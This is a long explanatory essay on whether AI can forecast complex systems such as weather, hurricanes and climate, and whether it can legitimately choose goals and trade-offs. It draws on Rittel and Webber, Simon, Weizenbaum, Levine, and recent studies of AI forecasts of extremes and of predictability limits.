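# Can AI predict complex systems, and can it set goals and trade-offs?

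## What does it mean to say that AI can predict but cannot choose goals?

Anyone who governs a city, a company or a country has to judge both what will happen and what should happen. Forecasters already use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict the weather, elections and markets. A common view is that advanced AI may come to predict how economies, climates and political systems behave, perhaps better than any person can, but that people will still have to set the goals and decide how much of one good to give up for another. Those who hold this view often say that normative questions, which are about what someone should do or value, resist computation.

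The strongest version of this view grants that AI could predict the consequences of any choice. Suppose a machine could give a government accurate probabilities for every consequence of every available policy over the next fifty years. Someone would still have to judge which of the possible futures is better. A faster machine or more data would not help, because which future is better is not a fact about the world. Weaker versions of the view rely on the current shortcomings of AI, so they become less convincing as the systems improve.

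### Forecasts, scores and objectives

A complex system has many interacting parts whose feedbacks make the behaviour of the whole hard to infer from the parts. A reservoir above a town belongs to one, along with the river, the dam, the farms that draw on the water and the town's residents. If the dam keeps the town dry for thirty years, people build on the flood plain, and the next flood does more damage than an engineer would expect from the river and the dam alone.

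Now suppose a storm is approaching. A probabilistic forecast gives each possible outcome a probability, such as an 80% chance that the reservoir fills by Friday. A conditional forecast predicts what would happen if someone took a given action. For example, the town might have a 25% chance of flooding if the gates stay shut and a 5% chance if the operator releases water today.

Forecasters often grade probabilities by the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Answering 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average did worse than that.

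Calibration is a narrower standard. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. But a calibrated forecaster can still be useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Those forecasts have a Brier score of 0.21. Conditional forecasts are harder to grade, because once the operator opens the gates, nobody can see what would have happened if they had stayed shut.

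To turn forecasts into a decision, a computer needs an objective function, the formula that scores outcomes and that the computer maximises or minimises. Suppose the operator wants the lowest expected loss, where F is the loss from a flooded town and L is the farmers' loss from the released water. Keeping the gates shut has an expected loss of 0.25F and opening them has an expected loss of 0.05F + L, so opening them is better whenever F is more than five times L. The factor of five comes from the forecasts, but they do not settle the trade-off, which is whether a flooded town is more than five times as bad as a ruined harvest.

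In this story, a low water level is an instrumental goal, which the operator wants as a means to something else. The residents' safety is closer to a final goal, which people want for its own sake. Few people deny that computers can find instrumental goals. Given the aim of keeping the town dry, a planning program can calculate that the reservoir should be lower by Thursday. The dispute is about final goals and how to weigh them against each other. It also affects forecasting slightly, because someone chose the Brier score as an objective. That score gives the same penalty, 0.64, to a 20% flood forecast before a flood and an 80% flood forecast before a dry week, but residents may well consider one of those errors worse than the other.

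### Wicked problems

The best-known case against automating all of planning comes from two Berkeley professors, the design theorist Horst Rittel and the urban planner Melvin Webber. Their 1973 paper, *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, attacked an ideal that they thought many people held. In this ideal, governance would be a continuous feedback process that searched out goals, identified problems, forecast changes, invented and simulated strategies, compared the results and corrected its own errors. They listed finding goals first, before forecasting. They called such a system unattainable and doubted that it was even desirable.

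They argued that social problems are "wicked", whereas a chess problem or an equation is "tame" because everyone can tell whether a solution works. They listed ten features of wicked problems. Peter Levine teaches public policy and assigns the paper to his students. In his blog post *can AI solve “wicked problems”?*, he traces the wickedness to three sources: the difficulty of getting knowledge, the need for moral choice, and responsibility. The ten features can be grouped roughly under these sources as follows, though several could belong to two.

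Four of the features are about missing knowledge. Planners have no list of all possible solutions and no way to test the solution they pick. Each problem is unique, so past cases are a poor guide, and each is a symptom of some other problem. Levine's example is a school system, which has a vast number of characteristics and causal ties to much of the society around it. He asks whether a massive language model (an AI system that learns from huge quantities of text to produce more text) could overcome this difficulty by modelling a large part of society. Nobody can settle that by reasoning alone. These are the features that better AI could plausibly lessen.

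Four more properties of wicked problems concern values. Answers to these problems are good or bad, not true or false. The problems have no definitive formulation and no rule for deciding when they are finished. People can also choose among explanations of a problem, and their choice affects what they propose. Someone who blames street crime on a shortage of police will ask a forecaster for different forecasts than someone who blames it on poverty.

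The remaining two features concern responsibility. Experiments on a society are impossible or unethical, and planners have no "right to be wrong", because the results affect other people and nobody can reverse them. A scientist is not to blame when a hypothesis fails, but a planner who builds a motorway through a neighbourhood can be blamed if the traffic forecast turns out to be wrong.

Rittel and Webber concluded that a pluralistic society has no undisputable public good and no objective definition of equity, and that it makes no sense to talk about "optimal solutions" to social problems until someone imposes severe qualifications. At the reservoir, there is a best option once the town has decided how F compares with L, but by their argument nothing in the problem itself determines that comparison.

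### Simon and Weizenbaum

Herbert Simon, who helped found AI research, made a similar division. In *Reason in Human Affairs*, he argued that reason can operate only after it has a set of "should's", the values to achieve, and a set of "is's", the facts about the world. Spender (2024) quotes this passage at the start of *Simon and Knight*, a study of Simon's sources, and finds the idea already in an undergraduate paper Simon wrote on how the Milwaukee city government divided scarce funds between competing aims. While working on that paper, Simon came to think that the choice of values determined what the facts meant.

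*Reason in Human Affairs by Herbert Simon*, Smus's notes on the book, quotes Simon's description of reason as "wholly instrumental". The notes also list the parts of the model of perfect rationality that Simon called "Olympian" and thought unsuited to human minds. In this model, a person has a utility function (a number for how good each outcome would be), a definite set of alternatives and consistent probabilities for the future, and picks the alternative with the highest expected utility. Better AI forecasts improve the probabilities, and a capable system might add alternatives that nobody had thought of. But the utility function has to be supplied at the start, because no other part of the model generates it.

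Simon's argument treats facts and values more evenly than the slogan people draw from it. He held that logic cannot justify either the should's or the is's, because any justification rests on further premises that somebody has simply postulated. This regress does not by itself separate facts from values. They differ because we can eventually score a forecast against what happened, as with the Brier score, but have no such obvious test for a final goal. That further distinction came easily to Simon, who, Spender recounts, called himself a logical positivist for a time. Logical positivists held that only empirically testable statements had scientific meaning, and that statements about values had none.

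Many philosophers reject the view that practical reason is only reasoning about means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* presents this view as a thesis that can be disputed. It has the awkward consequence that people would not be irrational to ignore morality if it did not serve their ends. Christine Korsgaard goes further in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, arguing that unless some principle directs people to adopt certain ends, nothing requires them to take the means to their ends. If she is right, a reasoner that is good only at means is not a coherent ideal, and the line between predicting and choosing goals needs a better defence than David Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought".

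Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, distinguished deciding from choosing on moral grounds in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of the book, deciding is a computation that people can ultimately program, whereas choosing comes from judgment, which can compare unlike things without first turning them into numbers.

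In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) argued that people should not program computers to do certain things, such as psychotherapy. He opposed psychotherapy by machine even if it "cured" people, because he feared that patients would come to see themselves as objects. McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had read Weizenbaum's book as a claim about what computers will never manage. Weizenbaum denied this and pointed to his own statement that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer might in principle attain, though he thought that intelligence would always be alien to some human affairs because a computer gets its experience of the world differently.

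In a passage from his book reproduced in *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024), Weizenbaum writes that computers can make judicial decisions, and may sometimes reach correct ones, but on "bases no human being should be willing to accept". His objection would still stand if a program outperformed every judge in the country, and it gives no reason to expect the program to get cases wrong. He also had a more practical worry, in a 1972 remark quoted in *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023), that when no human is responsible for a machine's output, nobody has a basis on which to challenge it. An institution could address this, for instance by naming an official who must answer for the output and hear appeals.

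### A current version

Predictions that AI will wipe out large numbers of jobs led Levine to ask two chatbots whether wicked problems might be a safe speciality for his students. ChatGPT replied that AI "can optimize for values, but it cannot choose them in a legitimate way". Claude put more emphasis on the inability of the people involved to agree on what the problem is. These replies are a good sign that the view has become common, but they are weak evidence that it is true. Levine thinks that if current models refuse to answer wicked problems, it is because their developers chose to make them refuse, and the developers could choose differently.

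Levine then considers three accounts of what people do when they decide a question of value. On the first, they act on what they happen to want and hate. An AI system feels nothing and so wants nothing, so people should decide together. But some people want terrible things, and if the only aim is to satisfy as many wants as possible, a computer could presumably calculate how. On the second account, value questions have right answers, given by utilitarianism (maximise total welfare) or some rival rule. A machine could then calculate what is best, possibly with less bias than a person. Levine doubts this because nobody has settled which rule is correct, and because good moral reasoning may not follow an algorithm, since people judge a school or a market as a whole and not variable by variable. On the third account, all moral opinions are subjective, including the opinion that everyone's wishes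 should count. Levine objects that it would then not matter whether people handed their decisions to a computer or rolled a die, when it plainly does matter what we do.

None of these accounts supports the common view that AI can predict but cannot choose goals. A calculation can include wants, a correct moral rule, if there is one, could be computed, and a thorough subjectivist has no grounds to object if a machine decides. Levine's doubt about algorithms comes closest to supporting the common view, but that doubt concerns how moral reasoning works and would need its own evidence.

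Levine's own tentative view is that AI resembles a social institution more than a brain. A labour market turns a vast number of preferences and decisions into wages. Integrated assessment models, which estimate the effects of carbon emissions and the costs and benefits of remedies, combine thousands of findings that no one person could master, yet they are still a human product. A language model likewise takes in human text and produces new text according to rules. If the comparison holds, AI can address disagreements about values much as law, markets and democracies already do, and people will be able to ask it for answers to wicked problems. It is still an open question whether its rules are any good, and Levine admits he is biased towards thinking they are worse than those of law, democracy or science. He fears that people will accept the answers anyway, because they are immediate and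 cost little, and will lose the value of deciding for themselves.

### Three arguments in one phrase

"Resists computation" runs together three arguments, and a person can accept any one of them while rejecting the others.

The goals argument is that facts and forecasts do not entail a goal. This is a claim about logic, so no forecasting record could refute it. An AI system that produced a list of goals would not refute it either, because the values might have come from its training data or instructions. Deriving a goal from premises with no hidden values would refute it, as would proving, in the spirit of Korsgaard, that anyone who reasons must adopt certain ends. Even if the argument is correct, it may matter little in practice. If people who disagreed about a policy mostly came to agree once they accepted the same conditional forecasts, their disagreement would have been mainly about facts,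 and a good forecaster would settle most of it.

According to the trade-offs argument, goals can be clear and still conflict, with no single correct weighting between them. (Philosophers call two values incommensurable when they have no common measure.) The reservoir example shows how to test this. If everyone who thought carefully about floods and harvests put F at well over five times L, the town would have no dispute left to resolve, and the argument would look weak if people agreed like this across many hard cases. It would look stronger if informed people kept disagreeing, or if one person's considered choices fit no stable set of weights. A program that outputs a precise weighting is not evidence either way, because it could do so even if no single weighting were correct.

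The legitimacy argument is meant to hold even if a correct answer exists and the machine has found it. A bystander who knows for certain that a defendant is guilty still may not pass sentence, because only a court may do that. Showing that a machine is accurate therefore does not refute the argument. A convincing case in which being right is enough to give someone authority over others would count against it. If people could authorise a machine's decisions, contest them and later withdraw the authority, as they can with many of the institutions that already bind them, the argument would allow a machine to set goals for other people, but only on certain terms.

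## How well does AI forecast the weather and its extremes?

People have tested AI prediction more thoroughly on weather than on any other complex system. Forecasts can be checked within days, and public agencies have long graded them against what happened. On average scores, AI models now match or beat the best conventional models for forecasts up to about two weeks ahead, which is roughly the limit that chaos sets on forecasting a particular day's weather. Researchers still disagree about how well AI forecasts rare events, such as record heat and the strongest hurricanes. Models have little past data on these events to learn from, and bad forecasts of them do the most harm.

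### How a learned weather model works

A conventional, physics-based model solves the equations of fluid motion and heat. It divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes, calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them over a short interval, and repeats the calculation from the new state until it reaches the forecast date. The leading models take hours to do this on a supercomputer.

A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network, a formula with millions of adjustable numbers that a computer tunes to fit data. The data is usually a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather over the whole globe. Meteorologists make it by combining past measurements with a physics-based model, which fills the gaps where nobody took measurements. The standard reanalysis, ERA5, comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and developers usually train on the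 years from 1979 onwards.

In training, the network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment, and often the state a few hours earlier. It outputs an estimate of how everything will change over the next six or twelve hours. The computer compares this estimate with the reanalysis, adjusts the network's numbers to reduce the error, and does the same across decades of weather. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, write the forecast as

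x(t + Δt) = x(t) + f(x(t), x(t − Δt)),

where x is the state of the atmosphere, Δt is the time step and f is the network. To forecast further ahead, the computer feeds each output back in as the next input. A 15-day forecast in six-hour steps takes 60 rounds of this. Errors can build up along the way, so developers often train on several steps in a row.

Many AI weather models are trained to minimise the mean squared error, which favours forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38°C or 42°C. A forecast of 40°C has a squared error of 4 either way, while a forecast of 42°C has a squared error of 0 or 16, which averages 8. Training therefore pushes the model towards 40°C, a temperature that won't occur. If the local record is 41°C, the model will not forecast a new record, even though there is a 50% chance of one.

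An ensemble can represent both possibilities. Weather centres usually make one by running a physics-based model many times from slightly different starting conditions. A learned model can also add randomness inside the network. GenCast, a Google DeepMind model, starts from random noise and refines it into a possible state of the atmosphere twelve hours ahead, evaluating the network 39 times for each step. DeepMind's newer design, the Functional Generative Network (FGN), needs only one evaluation per step. FGN combines four separately trained networks and randomly perturbs each one to produce more forecasts (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*).

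FGN trains on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature. For every temperature z, the CRPS takes the difference between the forecast probability of a result of z or lower and the actual outcome (1 if the result was z or lower, 0 if it was higher). It squares these differences and adds them up over all z. A forecast gets the best expected score when it matches the true probabilities, so the network no longer improves its score by blurring 38°C and 42°C into 40°C.

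AI weather models take a lot of computing power to train but little to run. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), one 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on a single specialised chip. When ECMWF (2025) began running its own learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one, it reported gains of up to 20% and said AIFS used roughly 1,000 times less energy per forecast.

Learned models still depend heavily on physics. Physics-based models help produce the reanalysis and, in most systems, the estimate of current conditions from which each forecast starts. Beucler and colleagues warn that if physics-based modelling deteriorated, the AI forecasts would too.

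### The hurricane seasons of 2025 and 2026

Every year, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) grades its own forecasts and those of the models it consults. It scores forecasts of a storm's track (where the centre goes) separately from forecasts of its intensity (its maximum sustained wind). It also calculates skill, the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than that of a simple baseline. For tracks, the baseline uses only the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms.

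In the 2025 Atlantic season, the NHC's official forecasts missed the storm's position by an average of 20 nautical miles (37 km) at 12 hours and 162 nautical miles (300 km) at five days, according to Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*. At two days, the error was 72% smaller than the baseline's. That was the first season in which the NHC used AI models in real time. One of them, the average of DeepMind's ensemble, was the only model in the comparison that beat the official track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead, by a small margin. In the eastern Pacific, it did especially well from two to five days ahead. NHC forecasters could see DeepMind's output before they issued their own forecasts, so these figures don't show how accurate those forecasts would have been without it.

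DeepMind's hurricane model has kept its lead into a second season. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, for storms up to 6 September. In his figures, the model had smaller track errors than the official forecast and every other publicly available model across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific.

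*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), which DeepMind and its partners published in *Nature* that August, describes WeatherNext Cyclones, an FGN trained on global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 past storms. On storms since 2023, the model gained more than a day of lead time on average, so its three-day forecasts were about as accurate as other leading models' two-day forecasts. Google DeepMind equates this with a decade of ordinary progress. The company says it does not fully understand how the model forecasts intensity so well on a 28 km grid. Meteorologists had thought that intensity forecasts needed much finer detail.

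Some of the people who evaluate the model also co-wrote that paper, including Franklin and John Cangialosi, the lead author of the NHC's report. This overlap is less worrying than it would be for most company benchmarks, because the model issued its 2025 and 2026 forecasts before the storms arrived.

Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, was hard to forecast because steering winds were weak and the models disagreed widely. Four days before landfall, the NHC predicted a major hurricane over western Jamaica, and its track was off by only 11 nautical miles. NOAA, the NHC's parent agency, ranked DeepMind's model as the top performer on Melissa's track, equal to or slightly better than the official forecast. About three days ahead, the model also gave forecasters unusual confidence that the storm would strengthen very fast. The NHC predicted a Category 5 storm from the moment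 Melissa became a Category 1 hurricane, which it had never done before, Freedman reports in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*. An NHC official and a DeepMind representative both cautioned him against reading much into one storm.

DeepMind's model had more mixed results with Isaias in October 2026. From the start, it predicted that the storm would head for the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore near Destin, while conventional models first predicted a track towards southeastern Louisiana. But the model forecast intensity less accurately than the NHC's blend of several models, NHC director Michael Brennan says in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*.

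The NHC generally uses AI by blending its forecasts with other sources. In 2026 it added DeepMind's model to some of the "consensus" aids that combine several models' forecasts, and its specialists decide how much weight to give each source for a given storm. In The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, Dan Brown, who runs the NHC's operations division, gives two reasons for keeping people in charge: individual models can change their projections wildly from one six-hourly run to the next, and a specialist also examines live aircraft and satellite data on the storm's structure. Forecasters also find learned models hard to check, because a meteorologist can look for the physical cause of an odd answer from a physics-based model, but a neural network's answer comes with no such explanation.

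Learned models are commonly weak at forecasting how strong a tropical cyclone will be. In 2025 ECMWF's AIFS beat ECMWF's physics-based model on hurricane tracks but had essentially no skill on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Chalumeau and colleagues found a similar split when they compared DeepMind's general-purpose FGN with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. On about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, FGN gave a higher probability than the ensemble to the places where the storm went, but its peak winds were too weak. ERA5 also understates cyclone winds, and FGN's winds stayed closer to ERA5 even after its developers had retrained it on sharper data. WeatherNext Cyclones also learned from actual storm records, which probably explains much of its better performance on intensity. A simpler fix also seems to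 work. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes a second network that learns AIFS's typical errors and corrects them, with results on 2025 storms comparable to those of leading systems.

### Can a learned model forecast something unprecedented?

The equations of fluid motion hold even in a storm stronger than any on record, but a neural network has only its training data and might fail in such a storm, when people most need a warning. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They trained several versions of a learned model called FourCastNet, one of them without any Category 3 to 5 cyclones in its data, and tested them all on Category 5 storms. All the versions forecast ordinary weather about equally well, but the one trained without strong cyclones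 could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. When the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, so it had evidently applied some of what it learned from storms elsewhere.

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), Zhang and colleagues tested learned models on real heat, cold and wind records, without altering the training data. They defined a record as a value beyond anything in the 1979–2017 data for that place and month. The learned models underestimated how often records would occur and how extreme they would be. ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, HRES, did better.

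Two papers from October 2026 dispute what that result means. Zhang co-wrote one of them, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares HRES with three learned models on the same forecasts for 2022, changing only the score. When the score counted errors only in cases where a record had occurred, HRES generally beat the learned models, as in the earlier paper. But that score ignores false alarms, so it rewards a model for forecasting records too often. Under a second score that included false alarms, HRES did considerably worse than all three learned models at longer lead times. This score has the opposite bias, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss.

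The counts for heat records show why the ranking flips:

| Model | Share of records missed | Share of record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast (learned) | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora (learned) | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather (learned) | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

The learned models forecast something close to an average of the possible futures, as in the 40°C example, so they rarely forecast a record. HRES forecasts one physically possible future, which sometimes includes a record that never happens. When Biegert and colleagues separated how informative the forecasts were from how well calibrated they were, the models' forecasts were about equally informative about extremes, though Pangu-Weather's were somewhat less so. Most of the difference came from calibration, which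 users can partly correct. Whether HRES or Aurora is better for heat warnings then depends on how much worse a missed heatwave is than a false alarm, which, as in the reservoir example, can't be determined from the forecasts alone.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which avoids comparing an average with a single possible future. They used temperatures over land in 2022, forecast half a day to five days ahead. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2, an FGN, had a Brier score 24% better than ECMWF's, and the operational version of GenCast had one 21% better. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

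Part of this advantage comes from correcting ECMWF's systematic errors. A standard statistical adjustment cut the physics-based ensemble's share of missed records to 9–16%, about the same as WeatherNext 2's, but the adjusted ensemble then forecast records too often. Its Brier score improved by 14% but remained worse than those of both learned models.

The result also depends on which dataset is used to identify the records. ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis are both estimates of the same year's weather. ERA5 contains 622,799 cases of record heat (one case is one grid square at one time) and the operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appear in both. The learned models clearly beat ECMWF's ensemble when scored against the operational analysis, on which their developers had fine-tuned them. Against ERA5 the results were mixed, and ECMWF's ensemble had the better Brier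 score for records at midnight Universal Time. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used readings from 5,778 weather stations. There, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at three days ahead and by 19% at three and a half days. About half of the station records were still hotter than any forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with about 62% for ECMWF's ensemble.

Zhang's finding therefore does not show that physics-based models are better at forecasting record heat. For a user who can work with probabilities, the best learned ensembles outperformed them in 2022, though this covers only one year and one variable. Sun's finding is harder to dismiss. A local heat record often goes only slightly beyond the local data, and a network may have trained on similar heat in many other places. Sun's team prevented this kind of learning from other regions by removing a whole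 class of storm from the training data worldwide. However, their experiment used an older model that produced single forecasts, and is worth repeating with a modern ensemble. Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out a failure to extrapolate, and Beucler and colleagues still describe weakness on unprecedented extremes as a fundamental limitation.

### Learned climate models

A climate projection is a conditional forecast that estimates how the averages and extremes of the weather would change if, say, carbon dioxide doubled, not the weather on a given day in 2070. Governments need these forecasts to choose a policy, but they almost by definition involve conditions outside a model's training data. The historical record also contains only one run of events, in which greenhouse gases, other pollutants and sea temperatures changed together. A network trained on that record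 can learn that these changes occur together without learning the effect of each.

The first results from AIMIP, a project that compares learned climate models, are consistent with this worry. The models simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024 using observed sea temperatures. Several reproduced its main features, including its response to El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. But some underestimated the historical warming trend, and the models' results diverged when the organisers warmed the sea surface uniformly.

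The ACE models, which Beucler and colleagues review, show where the failures come from. They imitate a physics-based climate model, and one version, ACE2, runs about 130 times faster than the original. Developers trained another version on simulations with today's carbon dioxide level, twice that level and four times it. This version then reproduced a simulation with three times today's level, including the change in extreme rainfall, but it only had to interpolate between levels it was trained on.

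The model failed when researchers abruptly quadrupled carbon dioxide. Its atmosphere warmed to its final level within about 90 days, far ahead of the ocean, which violated the conservation of energy. Another version, trained on a simulation of recent history, warmed far too little when given real sea temperatures with carbon dioxide held at its 1979 level. Carbon dioxide and sea temperature had risen together in its training data, and the network had not separated their effects.

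The developers added training simulations in which carbon dioxide and sea temperature varied independently, including combinations that have never occurred. The new version separated the two effects much better, even on combinations kept out of training, and it needed about 25% fewer training samples than either earlier version. But these simulations came from a physics-based model, so a network trained on them can reproduce that model's errors.

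A hybrid model keeps the physical equations and uses learned parts only where the equations are too coarse or too uncertain. CliMA, one such project, learns snow behavior directly from observations, because the snow conditions of a warmer world probably already exist somewhere on Earth. Clouds are harder to learn from observations because they respond to both temperature and carbon dioxide itself, which have risen together. CliMA therefore calculates radiation from physics and learns only the small-scale mixing of air in and around clouds.

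Nobody can yet check any of these models against the climate of 2070, and the same is true of physics-based models. Testing a network on simulations that its developers held back shows how closely it reproduces the physics-based model it was trained on, but physics-based models still give different estimates of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause.

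## How far ahead can any computer see?

People give four reasons for thinking that no computer could predict a complex system far ahead. Chaos magnifies small errors, which is why a particular day's weather can't be forecast more than two weeks ahead. Some systems can be predicted only by working through every step, the necessary data may be missing, and nobody can know in advance what people will discover. All four are real obstacles, but each rules out only some kinds of forecast.

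### Chaos and the two-week limit

In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting states grow apart exponentially until they have no more in common than two states picked at random. If the initial error is e₀ and errors double every τ days, the error after t days is

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/τ).

A forecast is no better than the long-run average once its error reaches some size E. If the error starts at e₀ and doubles every τ days, this happens after τ × log₂(E/e₀) days, which is called the predictability horizon. If errors double every two days, measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends the horizon by 2 × log₂(1000), or about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds another 20. The accuracy required rises quickly, but no date is out of reach in principle. The three-equation model that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 behaves this way.

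In 1969 Lorenz made a more pessimistic argument, which Palmer calls the real butterfly effect in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024). Air moves on many scales, and errors grow faster on the smaller ones. Errors in the position of a low-pressure system double every three days or so, errors in the clouds inside it double sooner, and errors in the eddies inside a cloud double sooner still. Because the small errors spread to the larger motions, Lorenz proposed that the forecast horizon is finite and "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

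Palmer illustrates this with a physics-based model that predicts low-pressure systems seven days ahead. If its observations are perfect, the only error comes from ignoring everything smaller than a grid box. Halving the size of the boxes confines the error to smaller motions, but if errors there grow twice as fast, this adds only 3.5 days to the forecast. The next halving adds 1.75 days. However many times forecasters halve the boxes, the total range of 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + ... never exceeds 14 days.

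Whether the sum stays finite depends on how the wind's energy divides among motions of different sizes. If the energy at wavenumber k (the number of waves that fit around the Earth) falls as k^(−p), a swirl of size L takes a time proportional to L^((3−p)/2) to turn over, and errors of that size take roughly as long to grow. Below a few hundred kilometres, p is about 5/3. Each halving of L then multiplies the time by 0.63, and a series that starts at seven days adds up to about 19. On larger scales p is closer to 3. At p = 3 the turnover time is the same for every size, so the sum grows without limit. According to Leung's *Finite or infinite predictability horizon?*, Lorenz thought the horizon would become infinite with that steeper spectrum, though he had no direct numerical evidence for it.

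Lorenz's argument is therefore a strong physical case, not a theorem. The main objection, which *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* tries to address, is that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow while emphasising results for the 5/3 spectrum. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid motion, really have a finite horizon. In *The real butterfly effect*, Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) concluded from simulations and operational forecasts that the effect occurs in the atmosphere, but only intermittently. It is more doubtful that the flap of a butterfly's wing could cause a tornado. In Physics Today's *Butterfly effects*, Pielke, Shen and Zeng argue that friction between air molecules would damp out the disturbance long before then. Their objection does not affect the argument about clouds and larger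 eddies.

The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's argument. According to *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), it comes from a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the atmosphere. More detailed simulations have since put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

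The two-week figure applies only to large-scale pressure patterns. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (Kieu, 2024) gives a forecast range of one to three days for the intensity of a mature tropical cyclone and one to two days for local rainfall. Averages over large areas and long periods can be predicted much further ahead. By 2013, ECMWF could predict the Madden–Julian oscillation, a band of storms that travels around the tropics, about 27 days ahead, and the monthly sea temperatures of El Niño months ahead.

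### The 33-day hindcasts

Vonich and Hakim claim to have beaten the two-week limit for forecasting individual days. They used GraphCast, one of the learned models that the record-heat studies tested, to make hindcasts, which are forecasts of past periods. They searched for starting states that would make it reproduce the actual weather.

The search began with ERA5's estimate of the atmosphere at a moment in 2020. The computer ran GraphCast for two days, compared the result with ERA5's record of what happened, and traced the error back through the network to find which small changes to the starting state would reduce it. It made those changes, repeated the process many times, and then lengthened the hindcast by three days at a time.

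Vonich and Hakim did this for 732 starting times, fitting each hindcast to 14 days of weather. After ten days, the error was on average 86% lower than in a run from the unadjusted state, and at least 77% lower in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted 32 days of weather. Those hindcasts of large-scale pressure patterns met the usual standard of useful skill for 27.5 days and still had statistically detectable skill at 33 days.

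Nobody could have issued these as forecasts, because finding the right starting state for 1 March requires the weather records for the rest of March. Vonich and Hakim say they have no way to find such states in real time. Measuring the starting state accurately enough would also be extremely hard. Small differences double about once a day in GraphCast, so by the formula above, 17 extra days of skill would require a starting state about 130,000 times more accurate.

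The hindcasts might show that good starting states exist. The changes to the starting states were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the current atmosphere, so the adjusted states could plausibly be closer to the truth. If Lorenz was right, no starting state should keep a model accurate for a month, because errors from the unseen small scales would ruin the forecast regardless of the large-scale starting conditions.

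The search may have overfitted: it can adjust about 10.8 million numbers for each starting time, and it may have found states that cancel out GraphCast's own mistakes. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the adjusted states to a different learned model, Pangu-Weather. The adjustments cut GraphCast's error four days ahead by 62%, but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%. Some of that gap has causes other than overfitting, since Pangu-Weather takes in only one of the two moments that GraphCast starts from and doesn't use vertical wind speed. On average, the adjustments also strengthened the tropical circulation, which other evidence suggests ERA5 makes too weak. But adding that average correction to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%, so nearly all of the gain came from changes specific to each case.

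Vonich and Hakim have since weakened their own claim. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting states unchanged and fitted a small correction to GraphCast, a different one for each of 36 starting times. Adjusting about 90,000 numbers, equal to a quarter of a percent of the network's size, reduced the ten-day error by 86%, about as much as adjusting the starting state did. A good fit therefore doesn't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong.

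They then allowed both to change, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. With this rule, the new starting states on their own cut GraphCast's error by 31%, compared with 79% without it. The gain in Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%. So part of the correction is probably real, but that part is much smaller than the headline figure. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that the 30-day result shows a longer limit on prediction, because they cannot tell where meaningful fitting ends and overfitting begins.

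### The missing butterfly effect

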